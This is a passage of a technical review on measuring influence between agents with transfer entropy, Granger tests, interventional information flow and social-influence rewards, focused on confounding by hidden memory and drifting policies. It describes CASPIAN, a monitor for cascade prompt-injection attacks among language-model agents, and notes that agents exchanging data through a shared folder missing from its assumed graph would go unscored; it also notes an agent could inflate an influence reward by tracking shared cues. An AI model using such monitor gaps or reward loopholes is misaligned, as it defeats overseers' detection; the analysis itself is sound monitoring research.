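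Conditioning can cause a worse error when the log is incomplete. Suppose a third agent posts the XOR of the source's action and a hidden fair bit, and the target later repeats the hidden bit. The source has no effect on the target, and the pairwise transfer entropy is correctly zero. Conditioning on the third agent's post, which is a collider, raises the transfer entropy to 1 bit, because the post and the source's action together determine the hidden bit.

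*Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2021) splits transfer entropy into "intrinsic" and synergistic parts, using simulated particles that align with their neighbours, with leaders given more weight than followers. The intrinsic part is the smallest conditional mutual information over all possible ways of garbling the target's current state, and the rest is synergistic. This separates information that comes from the source alone from information that needs both agents, but it does not distinguish influence from a common cause. In the hidden-bit example, the target's current state is irrelevant, so garbling it changes nothing and all 0.32 bits count as intrinsic flow from the source. Sattari and colleagues say that transfer entropy cannot establish causality unless the analyst accounts for hidden variables.

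### Information flow under intervention

In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a causal alternative to transfer entropy called information flow. It keeps the mathematics of mutual information but replaces probabilities estimated from logs with interventional ones. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, a 2020 paper, gives their definition in do() notation.

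1. Choose a set of background variables S and set them to values s.
2. Set the source's action to a, drawn at random with the probability it would have once S is fixed, p(a | do(s)).
3. Observe the target's action b, which has probability p(b | do(a, s)).
4. Calculate the mutual information between a and b, and average over the values s in proportion to how often they normally occur.

I(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a, s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a, s)) / Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′, s)) ]

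The outer sum runs over all values of s, a and b, and the inner sum over all actions a′. Because an intervention sets a, nothing upstream of the source can create a dependence. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) interprets the version with no background variables as a measure of the source's total effect. It interprets the version that fixes other variables as a controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when those variables cannot respond.

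The table compares the measures on the systems described so far. The hidden bit is Z in the first and third rows and K in the last.

| System | Transfer entropy, pairwise | Transfer entropy, given the hidden bit | Information flow, no background variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit drives both agents, no influence | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| No hidden bit, target copies source | 0.32 | – | 0.32 |
| Hidden bit drives both agents, target avoids source's action | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
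| Target plays XOR of source's action and hidden bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, information flow is zero only where there is no influence. It fails on XOR because it averages over K, as the interventional probabilities do. If the experimenter puts K in the set S, the flow is 1 bit. In every row with a hidden bit, fixing that bit gives the same number as conditioning on it, because nothing else confounds the two agents.

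In the third row, the source shifts the target's probabilities by 40 percentage points at every step, but the conditional transfer entropy is only 0.05 bits. When Z is 1, the source plays 1 nine times out of ten, so its action seldom varies and provides little information. If a coin toss chose the action at each value of Z, the conditional transfer entropy would be 0.17 bits. If the source copied Z perfectly, it would be zero. Transfer entropy therefore depends on how much the source's action varies as well as on how strongly the target responds, so two sources with the same effect can get very different scores.

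Lizier and Prokopenko found the same thing in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, most of the row settles into a pattern that repeats every few steps. Each cell's past there predicts its future, so the transfer entropy from its neighbour is close to zero, even though setting the neighbour to another value would change the cell. Over the whole system, they measured 0.080 bits of pairwise transfer entropy from the cell on the left, 0.193 bits of complete transfer entropy and 0.523 bits of information flow. The same can happen with agents that follow a routine. If one agent commits code every hour and each commit triggers a test run by another agent, the timing of past test runs predicts the next one, and the commits add almost nothing to the forecast.

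Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow first, to find which sources have an effect, and then transfer entropy, to describe how much those sources improve a prediction. Information flow requires interventional probabilities, which are difficult to get. An analyst needs to intervene in the system, know its rules, or have a log that contains enough variables to close the backdoor paths and every relevant combination of source action and circumstances. A log that omits Z satisfies none of these conditions.

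*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, a 2020 paper, raises a different objection. An intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the flows in the undisturbed system. The objection carries some weight if the aim is to describe normal operation, but less if the aim is to find out what would have happened had the source acted otherwise, since that question is already about a changed system.

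### CASPIAN: scores between language-model agents

Recent work applies transfer entropy to agents that exchange text. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built a monitor for cascade attacks, in which a malicious instruction enters at one agent and spreads to others. The monitor scores influence from agent i to agent j separately in four channels: messages, shared memory, tool calls, and execution data such as response time, token counts and errors. The score in channel c at turn t is

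a(i → j, c, t) = I( u(t) ; v(t) | h(t − 1) )

Here u is a compact vector for the source's activity in the channel, v is one for the target's, and h is an exponential moving average of the target's earlier vectors, which gives older turns less weight. CASPIAN predicts v from h and measures how strongly u depends on the part of v that the prediction leaves unexplained. The estimator transforms each variable to a Gaussian scale by rank and then uses only covariances. The result is close to a Granger test on transformed data, by the equivalence that Barnett and colleagues proved. The estimator would give zero for an XOR relation even if the log included the hidden bit.

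The scores form a matrix, and the monitor raises an alarm when the matrix changes in characteristic ways, for example when total influence grows and spreads across channels. Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in four multi-agent software frameworks. In the AutoGen framework, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run) was 0.942, compared with 0.818 for the best competing detector. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN caught 86.8% of attacks. For the LLM Debate framework, the paper gives two AUROC values with the same language model, 0.915 and 0.875. The lower value fits better with the paper's results by type of attack, which range from 0.858 to 0.894.

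Conditioning on the target's history raised the AUROC across all settings from 0.797, for a version that used plain mutual information, to 0.906 for the full system. The monitor also correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of successful cascades, depending on benchmark and framework. It correctly identified both the origin and two other key agents in 33% to 51%.

These results show that the scores are useful for detecting attacks, but they are weaker evidence that each score measures influence. If two agents read the same poisoned document, the scores between them may rise together and correctly set off an alarm, even though neither agent influenced the other. The attribution tests come closer to testing influence because their labels come from the attack specifications and from recorded references between agents, but nobody removed a source's message to see whether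 the target would have behaved differently.

Venkatesh and colleagues define a source as having causal influence when its activity gives directional, predictive information about the target's behaviour beyond the target's own history in that channel and the assumed graph of possible interactions. They do not assume that anyone can intervene. By this definition, the 0.32 bits in the hidden-bit example would be causal influence.

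They also state that conditioning on the target's history reduces false influence from shared prompts and common task context. That is plausible for a prompt that stays the same throughout the run, because the target's earlier turns already reflect it. It does not work for a shared input that arrives during the current turn, such as a new user instruction, a freshly retrieved page or a slow server that delays both agents, because the history contains no trace of it. The formula takes u and v from the same turn, so a simultaneous shock to both agents counts towards the score. The formula also does not condition on other agents or on the target's other channels, so a third agent that writes to both can create a link between them even when the log contains all its messages.

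The assumed graph of which agents can communicate can also hide influence. CASPIAN discards any event between two agents if the graph does not connect them, so the score between them is always zero. If two such agents find a shared folder that nobody included in the graph, the scores will not reflect anything they exchange there.

### Semantic transfer entropy: withholding one speaker's text

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, avoid turning messages into vectors. They use a language model's own probabilities for text. Writing B for the target's next post, A for the source's earlier posts and C for everyone else's, semantic transfer entropy is

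average of [ log p(B | B's past, A's past, C's past) − log p(B | B's past, C's past) ]

Given the conversation, the language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target's next post. It then predicts the same tokens with its attention to the source's recent posts blocked. The estimate, in bits per token, is the difference in the post's log probability divided by the number of tokens. Blocking attention keeps every other word in its place, whereas deleting the source's posts would change how the model processes all later posts.

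In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the score averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. In recorded counselling sessions, the score from therapist to client was 1.62 in the 23 sessions that experts rated as low quality and 0.76 in the 110 they rated as high quality. Goodall and colleagues attribute this difference to good therapists following the client's lead in this type of counselling. A high score does not mean that persuasion was effective. Scores were lower when persuaders told personal stories, perhaps because such stories are little help in predicting the other person's reply.

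The blocking procedure can itself bias the estimate in either direction. It blocks attention to the source's text only for the tokens of the post under test. The model still processes the target's earlier posts with access to the source's text, so some of the source's content can reach the prediction through those posts and lower the estimate. A conversation with blocked attention is also unlike anything in the model's training data, and this disruption could raise the estimate for reasons unrelated to the source's words. The main results held with three different language models.

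What the language model never reads matters more for measuring influence. The formula conditions on all the other speakers, so unlike CASPIAN's formula, it can account for a recorded third agent that prompted both the source and the target. It cannot account for common causes outside the transcript. Goodall and colleagues say that a causal reading requires, among other conditions, that there be no hidden confounders, such as shared context, topic or speaker background. They suggest calling the quantity "directed predictive coupling" when the conditions are in doubt. One of their experiments has an obvious common cause, because a single call to a language model wrote both sides of each conversation from one prompt, which specified the topic and how rigid or flexible each speaker should be.

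AI agents can share more kinds of background than people do. Two agents may have the same system prompt, the same retrieved documents and even the same weights, in which case they tend to choose the same phrases for the same problem. Suppose two coding agents privately read a bug report that points to one of eight equally likely modules. The source posts the module's name, and the target, which ignores the post, names the same module a minute later. A good language model predicts the name almost perfectly when given the source's post. Without the post, it can do no better than one in eight, so the score for that message is about 3 bits although the influence is zero. If the analyst adds the bug report to the transcript for both predictions, the 3 bits should disappear, provided that the log contains the report and the language model is good enough to use it.

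## Hidden memory and policies that change during learning

The bug report in the coding example affected a single message, but agents also share lasting background, such as a briefing that both received at the start of a run and follow at every step. Granger causality and transfer entropy account for lasting state by conditioning on the target's past actions, which works only to the extent that those actions reveal what the target remembers. Training causes a related problem because an agent that is still learning changes its policy while its actions are being logged.

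### Why the measures condition on the target's past

Suppose the target tends to repeat its actions and the source copies them. The source's last action then predicts the target's next one, even though only the target influences the source. Lagged mutual information would wrongly count this as influence by the source. *Measuring Information Transfer*, the paper that introduced transfer entropy, describes the lag as a rather ad hoc way of giving mutual information a direction. Conditioning on the target's past fixes the problem in this case, because the source's action only repeats information already in that past.

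Ideally, the analyst would condition on the target's whole internal state. *Causal graph for two coupled systems* (Wibral, Pampu and colleagues, 2013) conditions on the states that feed directly into the one being predicted, which blocks the other paths into it. But an AI agent's log usually contains its actions, which depend on its internal state but may reveal little of it.

A long record can sometimes make up for unlogged memory. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) explain in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* that in a partially observable environment, an agent's latest observation is generally not enough to predict what comes next. The agent needs its full history of actions and observations, or a "belief", which is the probability of each possible state given that history and keeps everything relevant to its decisions. In one example, robots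 search a house for a lost object. A robot's current room doesn't show which rooms it has already searched, so an analyst who conditions only on its last position will predict its next move badly. Even a full list of its positions leaves out what its sensors detected. The robots also start with the same estimate of where the object is likely to be, so two of them may head for the same room without any contact.

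Reconstruction theorems show that, for some deterministic systems, a long enough series of readings determines the hidden state. *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy* (2016) uses such theorems to infer links between systems with hidden variables. Agents that sample their actions from a distribution are not deterministic, so their past actions usually narrow down the hidden state but do not fully determine it.

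### A bit that both agents remember

In the hidden-bit example, the environment drew a new bit at every step. Now suppose both agents receive the same bit M at the start of a run and keep it. M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the log omits it. Each action by either agent matches M with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and neither agent responds to the other. The analyst pools the logs of many runs, each with its own bit.

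Without conditioning on the target's past, the source's last action gives 0.32 bits of information about the target's next action, as before. But the target's earlier actions are also noisy readings of M. If the target's last action was 1, M is 1 with probability 0.9, and the target's next action will be 1 with probability 0.82. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Adding the source's last action provides another reading of M:

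- With probability 0.82, the two readings agree. The target's next action then matches them with probability 0.89, which leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty.
- With probability 0.18, they disagree and cancel out, which leaves the full 1 bit.

The average is 0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.59 bits, so the transfer entropy is 0.68 − 0.59 = 0.09 bits. Each further action the target takes makes another reading less valuable.

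| Past target actions conditioned on | False transfer entropy from source to target (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |

These values are exact, so longer logs would not reduce them. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems satisfying detailed balance* (2025) gives another exact example, in which a system moves at random among four states. One recorded variable, X, has the same value in two of the states. The transfer entropy from X to another variable is positive when the analyst omits a third variable that distinguishes all four states, and zero when she conditions on it.

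The table uses only the source's last action. Including more of the source's past makes the error larger, because each extra action gives more information about M. With one past action of the target and five of the source, the false transfer entropy is 0.20 bits, more than twice the 0.09 in the table. An analyst who lengthens only the source's history to detect delayed influence will therefore measure more false influence.

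The decline in the table also depends on the bit staying the same. If the briefing contains a separate random bit for each step, like a schedule that both agents follow, the false transfer entropy stays at 0.32 bits however much history the analyst includes, as in the hidden-bit example. Real briefings probably fall between these extremes, with some instructions that apply throughout and others that apply only once.

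Long histories also make estimation harder. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) gives the number of usable samples as the length of the series minus the longer of the two histories, but the larger problem is the number of possible histories. Ten past actions with two options each have 1,024 possible combinations, and the analyst has to estimate the target's behaviour after each one. For two unrelated agents that act by tossing fair coins, an estimate based on counts from a log of 10,000 steps would be too high by about 0.08 bits on average. Directed information, which Bai (2025) uses in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* to describe how language models generate text, conditions on the entire past instead of a fixed window. The analyst then doesn't have to choose a history length, but the number of possible histories grows with every step.

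### Kinds of memory in AI agents

How well past actions reveal memory depends on how an agent stores it. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. If those numbers affect every action, as M does, recent behaviour may reveal much of the relevant memory. If the network stores something it will need only at the end of an episode, its earlier behaviour may not reveal it at all.

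Retrieval stores make this second pattern common in language-model agents. The agent saves notes or documents outside its context (the text the model reads before it answers) and looks them up when they seem relevant. Suppose two agents save the same deployment instructions on Monday and first use them on Friday. The target's messages from Tuesday to Thursday do not help predict its actions on Friday, but the source's first message that day may predict them very well.

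A different problem arises from compaction, in which the software running an agent replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the conversation has grown too long for the model. The log may still contain the full conversation, which the target can no longer read, but not the summary that replaced it. A language model can summarize the same conversation differently each time, so the analyst can't determine from the full conversation which details survived. If a coordinating program gives two agents the same summary, the summary's omissions and errors become a common cause of both agents' actions.

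Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and logs often omit it. If the model can read this reasoning again on later turns, it is memory. For example, an agent may decide on turn 3 to distrust a data source and act on that decision only on turn 20, without mentioning it in any message in between. When the software deletes the reasoning after each turn, the reasoning only adds variation to that turn's answer.

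### One-way influence that looks mutual

Hidden memory can also make a one-way influence look mutual. Suppose M is a note that the target writes at the start of each run and the source can read. Each agent's actions match the note with probability 0.9. The only influence runs from the target to the source, through the note. The logged actions have the same probabilities as in the persistent-bit example, so the transfer entropy, computed with one past action from each agent, is 0.09 bits in both directions. An analyst would conclude that the two agents influence each other equally.

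The result is worse if the source copies the note perfectly. The source then repeats the same action throughout the run, so its past fully predicts its next action and the transfer entropy from target to source is zero. From source to target, where there is no influence, the transfer entropy is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits, because the note can be read exactly from the source's action.

Noise in the log of a drifting target produced a false Granger statistic for the same reason. When the log records the driving agent's state imperfectly, the driven agent's behaviour provides extra information about that state. Slow sampling can also make a one-way link look mutual. *Spurious causalities due to low temporal resolution* (2012) notes that statisticians and econometricians already knew this, but physicists had overlooked it.

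### Shared briefings and remembered messages

An analyst can log the target's memory and condition on it. This works in the persistent-bit example. Once the analyst knows M, the source's action adds no information about the target's next action, so the transfer entropy is zero. M is a confounder there because it reached both agents from outside.

Memory can also mediate influence. Suppose the source tosses a fair coin and sends the result to the target at the start of a run. The target saves it, and forty steps later takes an action that matches it with probability 0.9. Forcing the source to send 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that the target plays 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so the influence is 0.8. The message gives 0.53 bits of information about the action. But if the analyst conditions on the target's memory just before the action, the message gives no further information, and the measured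 influence is zero.

Conditioning on past actions can have the same effect more gradually. If the target acts on the saved message at every step, its earlier actions reveal the message. The information the message adds about the next action falls from 0.53 bits when conditioning on no past actions to 0.21 with one, 0.12 with two and 0.06 with three, even though changing the message would still change every action by the same amount. Transfer entropy therefore captures mainly the source's influence on the first action after the message and little of its influence on later ones.

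A source that tells the target something new can produce the same logged messages and actions as a source that repeats a line from a briefing both agents received. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know how and when the information entered the target's memory.

The relevant memory for estimating one message's effect is the target's memory just before it received the message. The message cannot have caused that memory, so conditioning on it preserves the message's effect, while conditioning on later memory may remove it. The same note can need different treatment for different questions. If the source sends an instruction at step 1 and repeats it at step 10, the saved instruction is a mediator for the first message but a confounder for the second, because the first message influences both the source's repetition and the target's behaviour. An analyst who wants the source's total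 influence over the run should not condition on the saved instruction.

### When agents are still learning

An agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are also a form of memory. They change slowly during training, and the agent's behaviour changes with them. If two agents both change over the same period, their logged actions can be statistically dependent even if the agents have never interacted.

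For example, suppose two agents act independently, and each cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first half of training and 0.02 in the second half. In the pooled log, the second agent cooperates on 48% of the steps where the first agent cooperates and on 18% of the others. This is because a step where the first agent cooperates is probably from the first half, when the second agent was also more likely to cooperate. The stage of training is a common cause of both agents' actions, although neither agent observes it.

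Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the shuffling test for transfer entropy performs on agents that are still learning to play two games. In one, a social dilemma, each agent decides whether to contribute to a common good and then sees only how many agents contributed. In the other, a coordination game, agents move along a corridor and their payoff depends on how many arrive together. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. At first they chose every action at random, but this share fell gradually to 2% after about 7,800 of 12,000 rounds.

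To rule out any real influence, Papadopoulos and Psannis paired agents from separate training runs. They tested 2,000 pairs in each game, comparing each transfer entropy with 200 shuffled versions at a 5% significance level. A sound test would have flagged about 100 pairs per game, but this one flagged all 2,000 in the social dilemma and 1,999 in the coordination game.

The test fails because shuffling destroys information about the stage of training. In the real record, the source's random early actions are at the beginning, so they indicate the stage of training and thus how the target is likely to behave. Shuffling spreads them over the whole run, so the real record almost always predicts the target better than the shuffled ones do. The test correctly detects that the two records are dependent, but the dependence has nothing to do with influence. The false transfer entropy values were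 also too large to dismiss. Their median was 0.012 bits, while 5% of the genuine links in the social dilemma were below 0.0075 bits.

Papadopoulos and Psannis ruled out several other explanations. Record length does not explain the failure, because a window of 4,000 early rounds gave false-positive rates of 99% or more, while a window of the same length from the middle of training gave 6.6% and 8.1%. The failure also occurs without agents. Sequences of independent coin tosses whose probability fell from 0.50 to 0.02 produced 2,000 false positives out of 2,000, while sequences with a constant probability and the same overall average had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Giving each agent its own rate of decline did not help, and conditioning on two past actions of the target or on the actions of other agents did not help either. When the source's record was shifted in time, which keeps its actions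 in order, the test still flagged 100% and 98.2% of pairs.

### Remedies for drifting behaviour

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three main remedies:

- Drop the first 8,000 rounds, so that exploration is constant in the rest.
- Keep every round but divide training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds, and shuffle the source's actions only within each block.
- Shuffle within blocks and also condition the transfer entropy on the block.

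The first version of the social dilemma had one learning agent per run and the coordination game had four, so the researchers added a version of the social dilemma with four learners. The table gives the share of unrelated pairs that each remedy wrongly flagged.

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
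| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and condition on block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, the only remedy that reached the intended 5% error rate in both original games. The results in the middle column weaken the case for it, because none of the three remedies reached 5% there and dropping early rounds did slightly better than shuffling, though not significantly. Dropping early rounds is not enough, partly because agents keep changing after exploration has levelled off. In the coordination game, a standard statistical test found stable behaviour in only 57% of the later records, compared with 96% in the social dilemma with one learner.

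A test that never detects a link has no false positives, so the researchers also added real links to the unrelated pairs. At each step, the target copied the source's previous action with a small probability. When this probability was 4% in the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning on the block as well detected 58%, and dropping the early rounds detected 48.5%. The ordinary test flagged every pair, linked or not, so its detections were uninformative.

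Shuffling within blocks does less well when the influence is slow. In another experiment, some agents ignored everything they observed and cooperated less and less on a fixed schedule. The learning agents in the same game could respond to them through the count of contributors. Dropping early rounds detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, while shuffling within blocks detected it in 43.2%. Shuffling within blocks preserves the slow decline, so the test treats the decline's effects as background.

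This is a serious limitation for studies of learning agents, because the influence researchers care about may work through learning. If a source's behaviour gradually teaches the target to cooperate, the target's weights are a mediator, and the resulting change in its policy looks like drift. All three remedies discount or discard slow change, whether it comes from a training schedule or from the other agent. They are better suited to testing whether the target reacts to the source from one step to the next than whether the source shaped what the target learned.

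The experiments used small agents with two possible actions, so the error rates will not carry over directly to language-model agents. The cause of the failure probably will carry over, since the failure requires only that both agents' behaviour changes during the log. Even with fixed weights, an agent's behaviour can shift as its context fills up or its store of notes grows. Shuffling within blocks can also fail when the blocks are too long. It wrongly flagged 31.75% of pairs in artificial data whose probabilities changed substantially within each block.

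Another approach compares many runs at the same round, which holds the stage of training constant. Papadopoulos and Psannis found one false positive in 30 tests of the social dilemma and two in 30 of the coordination game. These results are encouraging, but there were too few tests to establish the error rate. The method would fail in the persistent-bit example, where the hidden bit differs between runs, and would report 0.09 bits at every round. Shuffling the source's actions within each run would handle that case, because every shuffled record would still come from a run with the same bit. But the shuffle would also hide the effect of a message that the source sent at the start and followed in its own later actions, because the log would look the same as if both agents had received a briefing.

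## Social-influence rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure influence using the agents' observed behavior. Researchers who train agents in a simulator can also run an agent's policy on any input they choose. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another.

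The basic version of the social-influence reward runs the target agent's real policy, so a hidden common cause cannot bias it as long as the researchers have stored all of the policy's inputs. A later version predicts the target's actions from observed behaviour, and it can wrongly count the effect of a shared memory as influence.

### Calculating the reward

In the basic version, the source acts first at each step, and the target receives the source's action as an input before choosing its own. The calculation changes that one input and holds the others fixed.

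1. Take the source's action a, the target's observation s and the target's memory u. The memory is the state of an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network.
2. Run the target's policy on these inputs to get p(b | a, s, u), the probability of each action b that the target could take.
3. Replace a with other actions the source could have taken, and run the policy again for each.
4. Average the results, weighting each alternative action ã by p(ã | s, u), the probability that the source takes it when the target's inputs are s and u. The average, p(b | s, u), describes how the target would act if it did not know what the source had done.
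5. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the result for the real action from this average:

c = Σ p(b | a, s, u) log₂ [ p(b | a, s, u) / p(b | s, u) ]

The sum runs over the target's possible actions. It is zero when the target's action probabilities given the source's real action equal the average. If there are several targets, the source's influence reward, c, is the total over all of them. The source's full reward is αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward from the environment and α and β are the weights on the two rewards.

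Suppose the source plays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the target copies its action with probability 0.82. The target then plays 1 half the time on average, and either source action earns 0.32 bits. If the source plays 1 only 10% of the time, the average probability that the target plays 1 falls to 0.244. Playing 1 now earns 1.06 bits and playing 0 earns 0.02, although the target copies both actions equally reliably. The reward is therefore higher for actions that are unusual as well as effective.

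Jaques and colleagues show that the average reward is a mutual information. If we weight the reward for each source action by the probability of that action, we get

Σ p(a | s, u) Σ p(b | a, s, u) log₂ [ p(b | a, s, u) / p(b | s, u) ] = I(A; B | s, u)

The product p(a | s, u) p(b | a, s, u) is the joint probability of the two actions, so the left side is the definition of mutual information. In the example with the rare action, the average is about 0.12 bits. The equality holds only if the outer sum uses the same weights as step 4. If a programmer drew the alternative actions uniformly instead, the average reward would generally exceed the mutual information.

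### The Cleanup and Harvest experiments

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games where each apple collected earns a point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply.

The table gives the group's final total reward. The plain agents used A3C, a standard learning algorithm. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards. In the communication version, agents earn the influence reward for the symbols they send each other.

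| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, communication | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the plain agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The scores come from the best settings in a random search, with five random seeds each. The results exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the group's total.

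High scores are only indirect evidence that the reward measures influence correctly, since a biased measure could also encourage useful behaviour. A smaller experiment tested the measure more directly. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could open the box or eat apples. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, while agents without it never did. The measured influence jumped when the box opened, so the reward responds to a large, known effect. The experiment had no hidden common cause that might have produced a false reading of influence.

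### A movement that signals apples

In one Cleanup run, only one agent, the influencer, received the influence reward. It learned to stand still except when going after an apple, while the others wandered waiting for apples to appear. At a moment of high influence, it moved towards an apple that another agent could not see, and the other agent's action probabilities changed. Jaques and colleagues interpret the movement as a signal that an apple was present. In a second example, the influencer did not head for the apple patch, which signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet.

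The researchers picked these moments from high-scoring runs, so the examples do not show how common such signals are. But they are good evidence that the source influenced the target at those times, because the calculation changed only the source's action and kept the target's view and memory the same.

A log without the target's view would not provide this evidence. Suppose there is an apple half the time, and the source moves exactly when there is one. Consider two possible targets:

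- The target cannot see the apple. It heads that way with probability 0.9 if the source moves and 0.1 if the source stands still.
- The target sees the apple and ignores the source. It heads that way with probability 0.9 if there is an apple and 0.1 if there is none.

The logged actions have the same probabilities in both cases, and the mutual information between them is 0.53 bits. But the influence is 0.8 when the target cannot see the apple and zero when it can.

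Adding the apples to the log does not distinguish the two cases. The source always does the same thing when there is an apple, so once the analyst conditions on the apples, the source's action provides no further information in either case. A record of what the target saw would distinguish them. Conditioning on the target's view leaves the full 0.53 bits if that view is the same with and without an apple, and zero if it includes the apple.

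### Access to the target's policy

Jaques and colleagues say that the calculation must condition on the target's LSTM state as well as its observation, to remove any dependence on earlier steps. They conclude that no unobserved variable can be a confounder, because they built all the models, know all their inputs and can store those inputs at every step.

This argument is sound for the basic version. The target's network calculates its action probabilities from s, u and the source's action. The two agents' earlier experiences can affect those probabilities only through s and u, which stay fixed. In the hidden-bit example, the target's policy gives the same probabilities whichever source action the researchers enter, so the reward is zero.

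The basic version also detects the XOR influence that transfer entropy misses. If the target's memory includes its private bit K, each source action leads with certainty to a different target action. Averaged over source actions, the target's two actions are equally likely, so the reward is 1 bit.

Access to the policy makes this work. An analyst with s and u in a log but no copy of the network would have to estimate p(b | a, s, u) from the logged steps, which is possible only where the source took different actions while the target's inputs were the same.

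Even with the network, the weights in step 4 can make a strong influence look negligible. In the apple example, a target that cannot see the apple is equally likely to see the source move or stand still, so the reward for moving is 0.53 bits. Suppose a programmer instead drew the alternatives from the source's own policy, and the source moved on 98% of the steps where it saw an apple. Nearly every alternative would match the real action, and the reward would fall to 0.002 bits.

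The basic version measures only the target's immediate response. If the source cleans the river and the target picks the resulting apples twenty steps later, the source gets no credit for that effect. The method also compares the probabilities of the target's actions rather than the actions themselves. The researchers call it counterfactual because it concerns one specific situation, but to find out whether the target's actual action would have been different, they would also have to keep the random draw that selected it.

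### A model learned from observed behaviour

Running another agent's policy requires centralised training, in which agents can access one another's networks. To avoid this, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of the other agents, built as a second branch of its network with its own LSTM. The model learns to predict every other agent's next action from all the agents' current actions and the modelling agent's view of the game. The source calculates its reward by entering alternative actions into its model and comparing the predictions.

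The reward now depends on a prediction from observed data. The model's prediction for an alternative action is based on steps where the source agent chose that action under its own policy. This prediction matches the effect of an intervention only if the model's other inputs block every backdoor path.

The paper's causal diagram covers the source's action at one step and the target's action at the next. According to the paper, conditioning on the source's current observation would be enough to close the back-door paths between these actions. The model also receives the source's LSTM state and the target's current action, which the paper says are included to help it predict.

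They explain that colliders, namely the next state of the game and the target's next memory, block the backdoor path through the current state. That explanation does not fit the path that matters:

source's action ← source's observation ← state of the game → next state → target's next action

The next state is a collider where arrows from the source's action and the current state meet, but a path that reaches it directly from the source's action is not a backdoor path. On the path above, one arrow enters the next state and another leaves it, so the path is open. Conditioning on the source's observation closes this path, because the observation lies between the state of the game and the source's action. So the researchers' conclusion is correct for a diagram that starts at the current step, but this part of their explanation is incorrect.

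### An earlier event that both agents remember

The conclusion fails once the diagram includes an earlier step, because the agents have memory. Suppose both agents see a light that is either red or green, and the light then goes out. This creates another backdoor path:

source's action ← source's memory ← light → target's memory → target's next action

The source's current observation is not on this path, so conditioning on it leaves the path open. If the light replaces the bit in the persistent-bit example, each agent plays 1 for green and 0 for red with probability 0.9. With a model that receives only the source's action and current view, which does not show the light, the source would receive a reward of 0.32 bits at each step for influence it does not have.

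The actual model also takes the target's current action as input. If that action also depends on the remembered light, the false reward drops to 0.09 bits on average. The source receives 0.03 bits when its action matches the target's current action and 0.38 bits when it does not.

Jaques and colleagues say that an inaccurate model would make the influence reward noisy. But an error caused by shared memory is systematic, and training could reinforce it. If the source followed the remembered light perfectly instead of 90% of the time, the false reward in the simpler model would rise from 0.32 to 0.53 bits. An agent could therefore increase its reward by following shared cues more closely, without affecting any other agent.

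Adding the source's policy memory closes the path, because that memory lies between the light and the source's action. If the model's input shows that the source remembers green, the model will predict that the target plays 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the source does, so the reward is zero. The same holds for events any number of steps back, because the source's action depends only on its current inputs, its memory and random draws.

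### Which memory the model receives

The source's LSTM state is therefore needed to remove confounding as well as to improve the predictions. But an agent with a model of other agents has two LSTMs, one in its policy and one in the model. Jaques and colleagues define u as the agent's internal LSTM state and list it among the model's inputs. They also describe the model as a separate branch with its own LSTM, connected to the agent's image-processing layer, so it is unclear whether the model receives the policy's memory or uses only its own.

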